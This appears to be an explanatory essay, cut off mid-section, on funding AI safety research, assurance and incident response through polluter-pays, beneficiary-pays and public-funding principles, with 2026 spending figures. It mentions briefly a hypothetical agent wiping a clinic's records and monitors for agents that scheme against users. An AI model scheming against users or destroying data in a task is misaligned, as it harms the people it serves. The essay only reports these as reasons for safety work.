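# Who should pay for AI safety research and assurance

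## What has to be paid for, and three answers to who should pay

Preventing and responding to harm from artificial intelligence (AI) requires paying for three kinds of work. *Safety research* aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do, rather than to make them more capable. Building a detector for a chatbot's false statements is one example. *Assurance* is testing, evaluation and auditing that gives outsiders grounds to trust or distrust claims about a system's safety. For example, an independent laboratory might check, before a model goes on sale, whether it will help a user break into a bank's computers. *Incident response* is containing, investigating and repairing the damage after a system causes or nearly causes harm. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) wipes a clinic's appointment book, somebody has to be paid to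 shut the agent down, work out what happened and restore the records.

There are three standard answers to who should pay. Under *polluter pays*, the party whose activity creates the risk or damage pays to prevent or repair it. For AI, that usually means the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Under *beneficiary pays*, those who gain from the protection pay for it, roughly in proportion to their gain. Under *public funding*, the government pays from general taxation, regardless of who caused the risk or gains from the protection. Each principle is narrower than its name suggests. All three come from environmental policy and the theory of taxation, and are much older than the AI industry.

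### Externalities, public goods, free-riding and incidence

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in the decision. The clinic's patients had no say in its choice to use the agent, but they now turn up on the wrong day. As an example of a benefit, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the orchard next door, whether or not the neighbour buys honey.

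A public good is something that everyone can use without using it up, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Scientific ideas usually qualify, as does a published method for testing models, but not a method that a company keeps to itself. Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once but its owner can keep others out, as with a film in a cinema. Assurance can be either kind of good. An audit report is a public good if anyone may read it, and a club good if it circulates only among the firms that paid for it. Because access to a club good can be sold, who pays depends partly on an earlier decision about what to publish.

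Free-riding is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. In the encyclopedia's worked case, Bob and Sally would each get 100 units of value from a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays all of it, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same goes for Sally, so they end up with no station. (Real people free-ride less than this arithmetic predicts, though enough to leave public goods short of money.)

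Incidence refers to who ends up poorer because of a charge, which may not be the party that hands over the money. Suppose a government imposes a levy on AI companies, meaning a compulsory charge on a defined group with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose. The companies would pay the government, but the law would not determine who bears the cost. It may fall on shareholders, on staff through lower pay, or on subscribers through higher prices.

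### Polluter pays

The first international wording of the principle comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly wealthy market economies coordinate policy. Under the OECD's *Guiding Principles Concerning the International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), the polluter pays for the prevention and control measures that public authorities have chosen to keep the environment "in an acceptable state". The principle came with a restriction on subsidies, largely because of concerns about trade. If one government bought the filters for its steelworks and another did not, the subsidised steel would undercut its rival because of the subsidy rather than better steelmaking.

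The original polluter-pays principle made no provision for victims. Thirty years later, the OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) pointed out that the original definition did not require a polluter to pay anyone. A factory that fits the required filter at its own expense has complied. On the strict reading that some countries wrote into their law, it owes neither tax nor compensation for the smoke that the standard still permits, so a neighbour made ill by that smoke has to try a claim under ordinary liability law.

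The OECD (1974) then recommended that, as a general rule, member countries should not help polluters with the costs of pollution control, whether through grants, tax advantages or other means. Any exception had to be selective, limited to a transition period fixed in advance, and free of significant distortions to trade. But in the same recommendation, the OECD called aid to stimulate experiments with new pollution-control technology "not necessarily incompatible" with the polluter-pays principle. This matters for safety research because it means that even the strictest version of the principle allowed taxpayers to fund some research into prevention.

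The OECD's *Recommendation concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989), which covers chemical plants and similar hazardous sites, is a closer precedent for assurance and incident response. Under it, the operator bears the cost of reasonable precautions that authorities require before an accident, and domestic law may also make the operator pay for containment and cleanup. Authorities may charge dangerous plants special fees to cover detailed inspections and emergency plans, and operators may pool their risks through insurance or a common fund. The 1989 recommendation still leaves compensation for victims' economic losses outside the principle, but it does not prevent countries from requiring such compensation under other laws.

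The phrase "polluter pays" gradually took on the wider meaning that most people now give it. Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says the polluter should bear "the cost of pollution", though only "in principle" and with due regard to the public interest and to trade. It doesn't mention prevention measures. The declaration treats compensation for victims separately, in Principle 13, as a matter for national liability law. By 2002 the OECD distinguished a strict sense, covering prevention and control, from a broad sense that also covers taxes, charges, cleanup and compensation. It found no binding international instrument that gave the broad sense a clear and precise basis.

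Anyone who applies the polluter-pays principle to AI developers therefore has to choose a version of it. In the strict version, a developer pays only for its own safeguards and mandatory tests, without public help. In the broad version, it also pays for the damage those measures fail to prevent. Research that would help the whole industry doesn't fit either version very well. The nearest thing in the OECD's practice is a fee on polluters that is returned to them as aid for pollution control. The OECD called this a redistributive charge and was willing to accept it in some circumstances.

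The OECD also expected polluters to pass the cost of the measures on to their customers rather than end up poorer themselves. Under the 1972 wording, that cost should show up in the cost of the goods that cause the pollution. The French text, the OECD's *Principes directeurs relatifs aux aspects économiques des politiques de l'environnement* (1972), is blunter and uses the verb *répercuter*, the ordinary word for passing a cost on. People who buy steel pay for clean steel, and buy a bit less of it because it costs more, as the principle intends.

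### Beneficiary pays

In an 1896 essay, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell called it "a blatant injustice" to force someone to contribute to an activity that does not further that person's interests, or that runs against them (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Wicksell therefore wanted spending and the taxes to pay for it to pass by unanimous vote (Johnson, 2006). People will agree only if they expect a benefit at least as large as their share of the cost, so nobody would expect to lose from a package that passed. The weakness is that a single voter can block anything or hold out for a better deal.

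Under a Lindahl tax, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, each person pays according to the benefit they get from a little more of the public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lindahl taxes would produce an efficient result if the government could see those benefits. Because it can't, it has to ask people how much they benefit, and people who know that their answer sets their tax have an incentive to understate it. Economists have designed schemes that make it in each person's interest to answer honestly, but the best known, the Groves–Clarke mechanism, needs large side payments to do so.

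One objection to polluter pays questions who the polluter is. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that when A harms B, economists were wrong to ask how to restrain A, because restraining A harms A. In one of his cases, a confectioner had run machinery for decades without bothering anybody much, until a doctor built a consulting room right beside it at the end of the garden and was disturbed by it. It took both of them to create the nuisance, and Coase thought the question was whether it would be worse to lose the sweets or the doctoring.

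In Coase's example, a rancher's two steers trample 3 tons of a neighbouring farmer's crop a year, and three steers trample 6 tons, at $1 a ton. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, and he gives up that $3 if he keeps it. The steer costs the rancher the same either way, so the law affects which neighbour is richer but not the size of the herd.

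All this assumes that bargaining is free, and Coase spent the rest of the article on what happens when it is not. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke drifts over a whole city, the costs of doing this can exceed the gains. Coase allowed that regulation might then do better, but warned that governments make expensive mistakes too. His argument implies that the facts of who did what to whom do not by themselves settle who should pay, though he was not arguing that victims should.

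AI looks much more like the smoke case than the cattle case, since the people at risk cannot negotiate with developers. Two points still apply. Holding back a model deprives the people who would have used it of its benefits, and the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply may not be the model's developer. For example, a bank may be able to block fraudulent transfers for less than it would cost a developer to train a model that never helps with fraud.

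### Public funding

The case for taxation begins with a condition that carries the name of the American economist Paul Samuelson. Since one person's use of a public good takes nothing from anyone else's, the right comparison is between the cost and everybody's benefit added together. The good is worth supplying if

$$\sum_i b_i > c,$$

where $b_i$ is the benefit to person $i$ and $c$ is the cost. If the good comes in larger and smaller amounts, supply should grow until one more unit adds as much to the summed benefits as it adds to the cost.

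The condition settles whether something is worth having, but not who should pay for it. Justifying a general tax requires a further premise, that no cheaper way of collecting the money will work. British lighthouses often relied on dues that shipowners paid in port, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, so the beneficiaries paid. John Stuart Mill thought in 1848 that nobody would build a lighthouse for profit without a compulsory levy, plainly because nobody can collect a toll from a passing ship, but ships can be charged where they dock. Whether AI has similar points where beneficiaries can be charged, perhaps at the sale of chips or computing time, is partly a practical matter.

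An advantage of general taxation is that nobody needs to prove who caused a risk or how much anyone gains. The drawback, which Wicksell objected to, is that people pay for things that do nothing for them. Economists sometimes answer that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but this doesn't help the losers unless someone actually compensates them.

### One project, three bills

Suppose an open method for testing whether models obey an instruction to stop would cost $100 million to develop. Three developers, A, B and C, would each gain $40 million from it through fewer failures and easier sales. The public would gain $300 million in avoided harm. The benefits total $420 million, more than four times the cost, so the project passes Samuelson's test.

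No developer will pay for the method alone, because it would spend 100 to gain 40. If all three split the cost equally, their combined gains of 120 would leave each ahead by about 6.7. But each would be ahead by the full 40 if the other two paid, and if one dropped out, the two still paying would lose 10 each. A contract that binds all three or none would be just enough to get the method built. It would fail if the cost rose above 120, even though the project would still be worth far more than it cost.

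So somebody outside has to divide the bill. The table shows three ways of doing it. The first charges each developer according to its share of the computing power used to train models (50, 30 and 20 per cent), as a stand-in for the risk it creates. The second charges each developer in proportion to its benefit. The third uses a general tax, ignoring any small part the developers pay as taxpayers. Each cell gives the payment and then the net gain compared with having no project.

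| | Gain | By compute share | By benefit | By general tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | 50; −10 | 9.5; +30.5 | 0; +40 |
| Developer B | 40 | 30; +10 | 9.5; +30.5 | 0; +40 |
| Developer C | 40 | 20; +20 | 9.5; +30.5 | 0; +40 |
| Public | 300 | 0; +300 | 71.4; +228.6 | 100; +200 |
| Total | 420 | 100; +320 | 100; +320 | 100; +320 |

(The benefit column is rounded.) The total is 320 every time. The whole dispute is about how to share it.

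Under the compute split, developer A is 10 worse off than with no project and will probably oppose it. Whether A has a fair complaint depends on the starting point. Using "no project" as the starting point assumes that A is entitled to keep imposing the risk for free. If the public is entitled to be free of that risk, A has lost only something it had no right to, and the polluter-pays principle does not require that the polluter gain from the project.

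Nobody loses under the benefit split, so Wicksell's voters could all agree to it. But the public pays 71.4 for protection from a risk that three developers created, because the risk threatens it most. Developers can also easily lower their bills by understating their gains. If each reports a gain of 10 instead of 40, its bill falls from 9.5 to about 3, and the public's rises to nearly 91.

Treating the public as one group obscures the people who lose under the general tax. Suppose the public is 100 people who pay 1 each, and 60 of them gain 5 each while the other 40 gain nothing. The 60 are each 4 better off, and the 40 are each 1 worse off. Under the benefit split, the 40 would pay nothing and the 60 would pay about 1.2 each.

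These results can change if developers pass their charges on to customers. Developer A comes out ahead again if it passes on just over 10 of its 50. If all three developers pass on everything, the public pays 100 through prices, the same total as under the general tax, but people pay in proportion to their use of AI. Developer A may not be able to pass its charge on, though, because C sells a similar product and has a charge of only 20.

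### How far an AI developer is like a polluter

A frontier developer strongly resembles a polluting factory in some respects. It decides what to train and when to release it, collects the revenue, and imposes part of the risk on people who never agreed to it. It also knows more about its system than outsiders do, just as a factory manager knows more about the factory's emissions.

The most feared harms from AI, however, have not happened yet. That alone doesn't rule out charging developers, since the OECD's 1989 recommendation already made operators pay for precautions before any accident. But while an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, no instrument can measure a company's share of a future catastrophe. Compute is a crude substitute, because a small model with poor safeguards may be more dangerous than a large one with good ones. The 1972 principle also assumed that a public authority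 had set a standard to meet. Where no authority has done so, a developer owes nothing under the strict version of the principle.

Several parties can contribute to a harm from AI. One company trains a model, another (the deployer) builds it into a product, and a user types the request that leads to trouble. In the 1970s the OECD didn't define the polluter, because it seemed obvious that the polluter was whoever controlled the activity. With AI, these parties share control. The OECD reports that the European Commission took a looser view in 1975. Its polluter could be someone who merely "creates conditions leading to such damage", and the cost was to fall at whatever point in the chain worked best administratively and economically. With waste, that might be the manufacturer of an object rather than the person who dumps it. A government could charge frontier developers on the same grounds,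 because they are few, rich and easy to find. This reasoning seems to me purely practical and quite defensible, but it gives up the claim that whoever pays is to blame for the harm.

The last difference is that safety work often improves the product. A chimney filter doesn't improve the steel, but training a model to follow instructions reliably is safety work that customers also want. Developers already have a reason to fund that work, which is where the 40s in the example come from. Public money for it would partly subsidize their products, and the OECD set out to prevent such subsidies. The argument for outside money is strongest for work that protects people who are not customers and that no customer would notice.

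### Five questions for every case

Laws that invoke one of the three models often work like another when money is collected and spent. Asking five questions reveals this mismatch, whether the case concerns toxic waste, gambling, new medicines or AI.

1. *Who paid first?* When a spill or a cyberattack is under way, someone has to spend money before anyone has settled who is responsible.
2. *Who bore the cost in the end?* This is the question of incidence, and it covers refunds and lawsuits as well as prices.
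3. *Did paying change behaviour?* A charge that rises with the risk gives a company a reason to reduce the risk. A flat fee raises money and may do nothing else.
4. *Who controlled the money?* A company that funds research or an audit may also get to choose the researcher or the auditor, and with them the questions.
5. *What happened when the payer was missing or insolvent?* Cleanup law has a term for the part of a bill that belongs to parties who are bankrupt, dissolved or impossible to find: the orphan share. Someone else has to pay it, or the damage stays where it is.

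## How AI safety research is paid for in 2026

Companies, private donors and governments all pay for AI safety research. Five of the largest donors gave or directed about $500 million in 2025 and look set to more than triple that in 2026. The main government programmes total roughly $310 million over several years. Companies may well spend more than the donors, but they publish so little that any figure is partly guesswork. By comparison, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million.

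### Why the totals differ

Any total for spending on AI safety research depends on what counts as safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The method grew out of safety research and is now a standard step in turning a raw language model into a usable chatbot. Developers are by far the largest funders if this work counts as safety research, but their contribution shrinks to that of some specialist teams if it counts as product development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for tracking how AI companies use their chips, needed a separate supplement to propose a boundary between capabilities research and other research.

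Donors' figures have the same problem. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy spent $43.2 million on technical AI safety, but $30 million of that was a single grant for general support to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and now a leading frontier developer. For universities, one set of estimates for 2023 ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether it included academics outside the small community that grew up around AI risk.

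The reported amounts also cover different things. Some donors report what they granted, while advisers report what they persuaded others to grant. Governments often announce a sum that they will spend over several years. Some money is counted twice because funds give to other funds. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024 is usually counted as government money, though $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups, hoping to make a profit.

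### What companies disclose

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure excludes the computing power used to answer customers' questions. It also covers only one week, and a large training run starting or finishing could change the percentage considerably even if safety projects stayed the same.

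The obvious benchmark for safety spending is an October 2023 proposal by prominent academics that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported that the signatories included three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and a Nobel laureate, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The proposed third covers more than safety research as the term is used here, because "ethical use" includes problems such as discrimination. It is also a share of money rather than of compute.

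Anthropic has its own reason for resisting the comparison. It pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the compute share does not measure the whole effort. (The caveat appears in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).) The point is fair, and a little algebra shows how far it can go. Let $c$ be the share of a company's research budget that goes on compute, and $s$ the share of the rest, mostly salaries, that goes on safety. With 6 per cent of the compute going to safety, safety's share of the whole budget is

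$$S = 0.06c + s(1-c).$$

If compute takes half the budget, 61 per cent of all the other research money would have to go on safety for $S$ to reach a third. If compute takes 70 per cent, the figure is 97 per cent. Above about 71 per cent, the company could not reach a third even if all its researchers worked on safety. These values of $c$ are assumptions, but a high value seems more likely than a low one for a company that trains frontier models. So Anthropic is probably well short of a third, though by less than the 6 per cent figure alone suggests.

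A single developer may spend as much on internal safety work as the largest donor spends on its entire programme. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which implies costs of about $15 billion. If between a tenth and a quarter of those costs went on research compute, safety's 6 per cent share would be $90 million to $225 million for the quarter, or $360 million to $900 million a year, excluding researchers' pay. This range is rough because it relies on a guess about costs and on data from one week in July.

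There is less public information about safety staff, and it is older. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had an estimated 5 to 20 safety researchers in 2023, and Anthropic had an estimated 10 to 40 among its 164 employees. Their salaries, doubled to cover overheads, came to about $32 million a year, including staff at the smaller company Conjecture. That estimate was almost certainly too low even then, because the allowance for overheads was based on nonprofits, which use far less compute than the developers.

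Anthropic seems to want better numbers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it undertook to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Compute is a sensible place to start. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Somebody can count chips and the hours they run, but an engineer who does both safety and product work may not be able to say how much of the day went to each.

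### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems that might otherwise threaten human existence. The company pledged the team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI's pledge was weaker than it sounded because it covered only the compute the company had secured by the date of the announcement. A company that pledges 20 of its 100 chips on these terms can grow to 1,000 chips and still set aside only 20, which is 2 per cent of the total.

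People familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024) that it never received the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised, and most other accounts agree. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, according to reports summarised by Quartz. Tech Brew, drawing on a 2026 investigation by the *New Yorker*, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. Growth in OpenAI's stock of chips is unlikely to explain the gap, because the team lasted only ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research, as Goldman (2024) noted from a Bloomberg report.

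These accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders, though they agree with one another. The pledge also had no enforcement mechanism. OpenAI did not regularly publish how it used its compute, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people talked to journalists. The executives who had made the pledge also decided each request for chips. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent projects", a category that would be hard to audit. Some researchers now propose minimum shares of compute for safety research, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where that compute would come from.

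### The AI Safety Fund

Companies also fund outside research, but on a much smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an AI Safety Fund that dates from October 2023 and totals a little over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Some of that money came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and from the charitable foundations Schmidt Sciences, Packard and McGovern. The Forum gives only a combined total and doesn't separate out the companies' share.

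Four of the richest developers and their philanthropic partners have put in about $10 million, once, in three years. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone takes in that much revenue about every 80 minutes, though revenue is not profit. Such a small contribution is roughly what one would expect from the free-riding argument, because published research by outsiders helps a company's rivals as much as the company that pays for it.

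The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, in 2024, it accepted only projects that studied deployed versions of models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This excluded unreleased models, which outsiders have the least access to. The fund called for proposals for the second round in late 2024 and announced the grantees in December 2025. It chose 11 from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, or around $450,000 each on average. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists work on biological threats, cybersecurity and AI agents. The grantees include the California Institute of Technology and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users.

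Control of the money has moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Nothing suggests that it has steered grants away from awkward subjects, but it is an association of the developers whose models the fund's independent researchers study.

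### The case for company money

A developer's own researchers can examine a model before its release, run experiments that no university could afford, and change the next model if they find something wrong. Outsiders who discover a flaw can only publish it and hope the developer fixes it. Company funding also comes closest to the polluter-pays principle.

A company that funds its own safety research also decides how much to spend, what to study and whether to share the results. It has good commercial reasons to make its models reliable, but weaker ones to study harms to third parties. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who say that the race for supremacy between laboratories, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. The Superalignment episode fits that view. When a safety team and a product team want the same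 chips, executives racing competitors have a strong reason to favour the product.

### Donors

Philanthropy has grown faster than any other documented source. The table gives approximate amounts for five large donors. The 2026 figures are projections, mostly from the middle of the year.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | For 2025, published grants from two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks generally |
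| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Money directed, mostly through advice to wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience", including biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Mostly grants to reduce existential risk from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Mainly academic research on AI safety |
| Total | $505m | $1,650m | Some money may appear twice |

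Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The $400 million excludes any grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish. The Longview projection assumes that the total on its website will rise by as much in the second half of 2026 as it did in the first, when it went from $89 million to $266 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and plans to give away $1 billion during the year across all its causes, so the $250 million for AI resilience is an estimate.

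Much of this money pays for policy work, training for new researchers, conferences and office space rather than experiments on AI models. The totals would be much smaller under a strict definition of safety research, but they would still far exceed the AI Safety Fund, whose entire endowment is about 2.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025.

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the donations to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists everyone who has given the institute $70,000 or more. The listed amounts total about $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving gave nearly $48 million, or 96 per cent. Almost half of the total arrived in one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and several government bodies. It describes itself as neutral on whether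 AI progress is good and accepts that some of its projects may speed that progress up, so it is debatable whether its budget should count as spending on safety research.

A long list of funders can be less diverse than it looks. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025, enough for it to plan to grow from 15 researchers to over 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave $55 million to found the Georgetown centre. Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the AI Safety Fund. The five supporters' money therefore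 comes largely from three fortunes and the developers. FAR.AI argues that a mix of funders protects its independence and helps it withstand changes in any one funder's plans. That is surely right, but the overlap among its funders weakens this protection.

### How much donor money is AI money?

If a donor's wealth consists of shares in AI companies, their philanthropy is partly industry money given indirectly. Donors do not publish their holdings in enough detail to show how much of AI safety philanthropy comes from this source, but the origins of their fortunes allow a rough range.

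The OpenAI Foundation is the donor whose money most clearly comes from AI, because its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Its $250 million would be 15 per cent of the five donors' total for 2026. A broader count would include fortunes from technology companies that now train advanced models. Moskovitz's came chiefly from Facebook, now Meta, and Eric Schmidt's from Google. Tallinn made money from Skype and then led Anthropic's first large investment round, when investors valued the company at $550 million. Counting all of these brings the share to about 79 per cent and leaves out only Longview's mixed group of donors. This higher figure overstates AI's share, since Moskovitz and Schmidt made most of their money from social networking and search advertising, and outsiders don't know how much stock they still hold.

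The lower figure will probably rise. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a rough analysis that should carry little weight, estimates the likely philanthropic capital at Anthropic to be $25 billion to $70 billion, after allowing for the risk that some of it never materialises. Even the bottom of that range is 25 times what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The pledges do not bind anyone to spend the money on AI safety.

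Donations from people who grew rich from AI are in one respect like a voluntary version of the polluter-pays principle, because the donors spend part of what they gained from creating the risk on reducing it. But the size of the gifts depends on share prices rather than on the amount of risk. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares could also lose money if the research leads governments to restrict AI. The United States, like many countries, gives tax relief on charitable gifts, so other taxpayers cover part of the cost without having any say in it.

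### The case for donor money

Donors can make grants quickly. Manifund, a small platform that makes its grants in public, can do so within days, whereas the AI Safety Fund took about a year to announce the winners of its second call for proposals. Donors can also pay for work that embarrasses a developer or that government departments don't yet know about. They were funding research on the risks of advanced AI in the mid-2010s, years before the British government set up its AI safety institute.

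Funders can also collapse. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money they had already received. In terms of the fifth question in the previous section, the payer was insolvent and the researchers bore the orphan share.

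The other objection to philanthropy is that a few wealthy people choose which risks the field studies and which organisations survive, and the public cannot vote them out. This reverses Wicksell's worry about people who pay for things they did not choose, because nobody is forced to pay but only the donors choose. A researcher who depends on one of them for 96 per cent of donated income would also find it hard to criticise that donor.

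### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

Some people who follow the field claim that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The claim rests on a tally of individually announced grants and programmes. The largest government items in that tally up to mid-2026 are as follows.

| Country | Programmes | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; Advanced Research and Invention Agency | $233m | $3.40 |
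| Canada | National programme | $36.5m | $0.90 |
| United States | National Science Foundation | $20m | $0.06 |
| Australia | National programme | $19.7m | $0.70 |

The claim is plausible for 2023 itself. That April, the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for a taskforce that became the institute. The tally lists $242 million from all funders for 2022 and 2023 combined, so the £100 million alone would make up about half of it.

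Governments seem to have entered the field suddenly in 2023, probably led for a while, and then fallen behind as donors expanded. The four countries' programmes come to $309 million over several years, while Coefficient Giving's published grants came to $400 million in 2025 alone. The tally does not show this because it excludes donors' annual totals, to avoid counting the same grant twice. Its figure for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025. It also compares unlike things, since the £100 million was a budget for a new government body, including salaries and offices, while the philanthropic entries are grants to particular recipients.

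Some official bodies barely appear in such counts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the federal standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The European Union's AI Office is mainly an enforcement body, and it buys research rather than awarding large grants. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing dangerous models, and Epoch AI lists it as a client for 2026.

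### What British taxpayers buy

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest of these bodies, with a budget of about £66 million a year by 2025. Some of that pays for assurance, in which staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. The rest pays for research by the institute's own scientists and for grants to others.

The largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which the institute announced in the summer of 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million to give out. According to a government statement reproduced by Granted AI, a grants website, £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI, with further support from Microsoft and others. British taxpayers therefore supply less than 79 per cent of the fund, though most totals treat it as government money. Its advantage over the AI Safety Fund is that the intermediary between the company and the researcher is a public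 body rather than the developers' association.

The UK AI Safety Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and awarded the first 60 grants to teams in eight countries (Griffin 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). If those teams share the full £27 million, the average grant is £450,000, though some of the money may be for a second round. One project belongs to LawZero, the Canadian nonprofit that Bengio founded, so UK taxes help fund a laboratory in Montreal.

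Whether that is a bad bargain depends on whether the researchers publish their results. If a team in Montreal publishes a better way of detecting deception in AI models, people in Leeds and everywhere else can benefit as much as if the work had been done in Sheffield. The institute has also made Inspect, its software for testing models, free for anyone to use, so other governments and developers don't have to pay to write their own.

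Other states clearly free-ride on Britain's public spending to some degree. On the figures in the table, British residents have paid nearly four times as much each as Canadians and more than 50 times as much as Americans, whose country is home to most of the frontier developers. The comparison is crude because the figures cover different periods, certainly miss some programmes and exclude private spending. Britain in turn free-rides on private spending in the United States, since American companies and donors pay for a great deal of research that British people use free.

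The British budget still looks surprising for spending on a public good. Britain produces about 3 per cent of the world's output. If it receives about 3 per cent of the benefit from what the institute publishes, the worldwide benefit must exceed £2.2 billion a year to justify spending £66 million a year on purely national grounds. It could well exceed that if the work even slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe. But a finance minister could reasonably ask why Britain shouldn't wait for someone else to pay.

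Part of the answer is that some of the institute's work is not a public good. Its staff can brief ministers on models that the public has not seen, and they can keep findings about weapons or cyberattacks inside government. Britain also gains experts it can call on in an emergency, and perhaps some influence over international rules. These benefits go mostly to Britain and may justify much of the budget by themselves, with the published research as a by-product that other countries get free.

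Developers also benefit without paying. When the institute finds a weakness in a model before release, the company receives expert testing at public expense and can sell a better product. Under the strict OECD version of the polluter-pays principle, a government that required such tests would make the company bear the cost. OpenAI's £5.6 million partly offsets the public expense, but it is a voluntary gift to a research fund and does not rise with the amount of testing its models need. Charging developers for tests would raise concerns about independence, and some evaluators refuse payment from the companies they examine.

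The argument for public money is accountability. Members of Parliament can question ministers about Britain's AI Security Institute, auditors can examine its accounts, and voters can remove the government that funds it. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Anthropic is accountable to the public in that way. The same control lets a government shift a public body's priorities or cut its budget for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI has become. The British government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" in February 2025, and the American body dropped "Safety" from its name a few months later, though a new name does not necessarily change what researchers do.

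## Free-riding: laboratory experiments and Britain's gambling levy

Every company payment described so far, from the AI Safety Fund to OpenAI's pledge of computing power, was voluntary. Since the 1970s economists and other social scientists have tested whether people will pay voluntarily for something that everybody shares, mostly by giving students small sums of money and letting them choose whether to contribute. Britain's gambling companies provided a much bigger test, because for years they decided for themselves how much to give towards research and treatment for gambling addiction. In April 2025 the government replaced these donations with a compulsory levy.

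### The standard game

Four players each receive 20 tokens. Without seeing what the others do, each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. A kept token is worth one token to its owner. A token in the project pays 0.4 to every player, including those who put in nothing. If player $i$ gives $g_i$ tokens, that player ends up with

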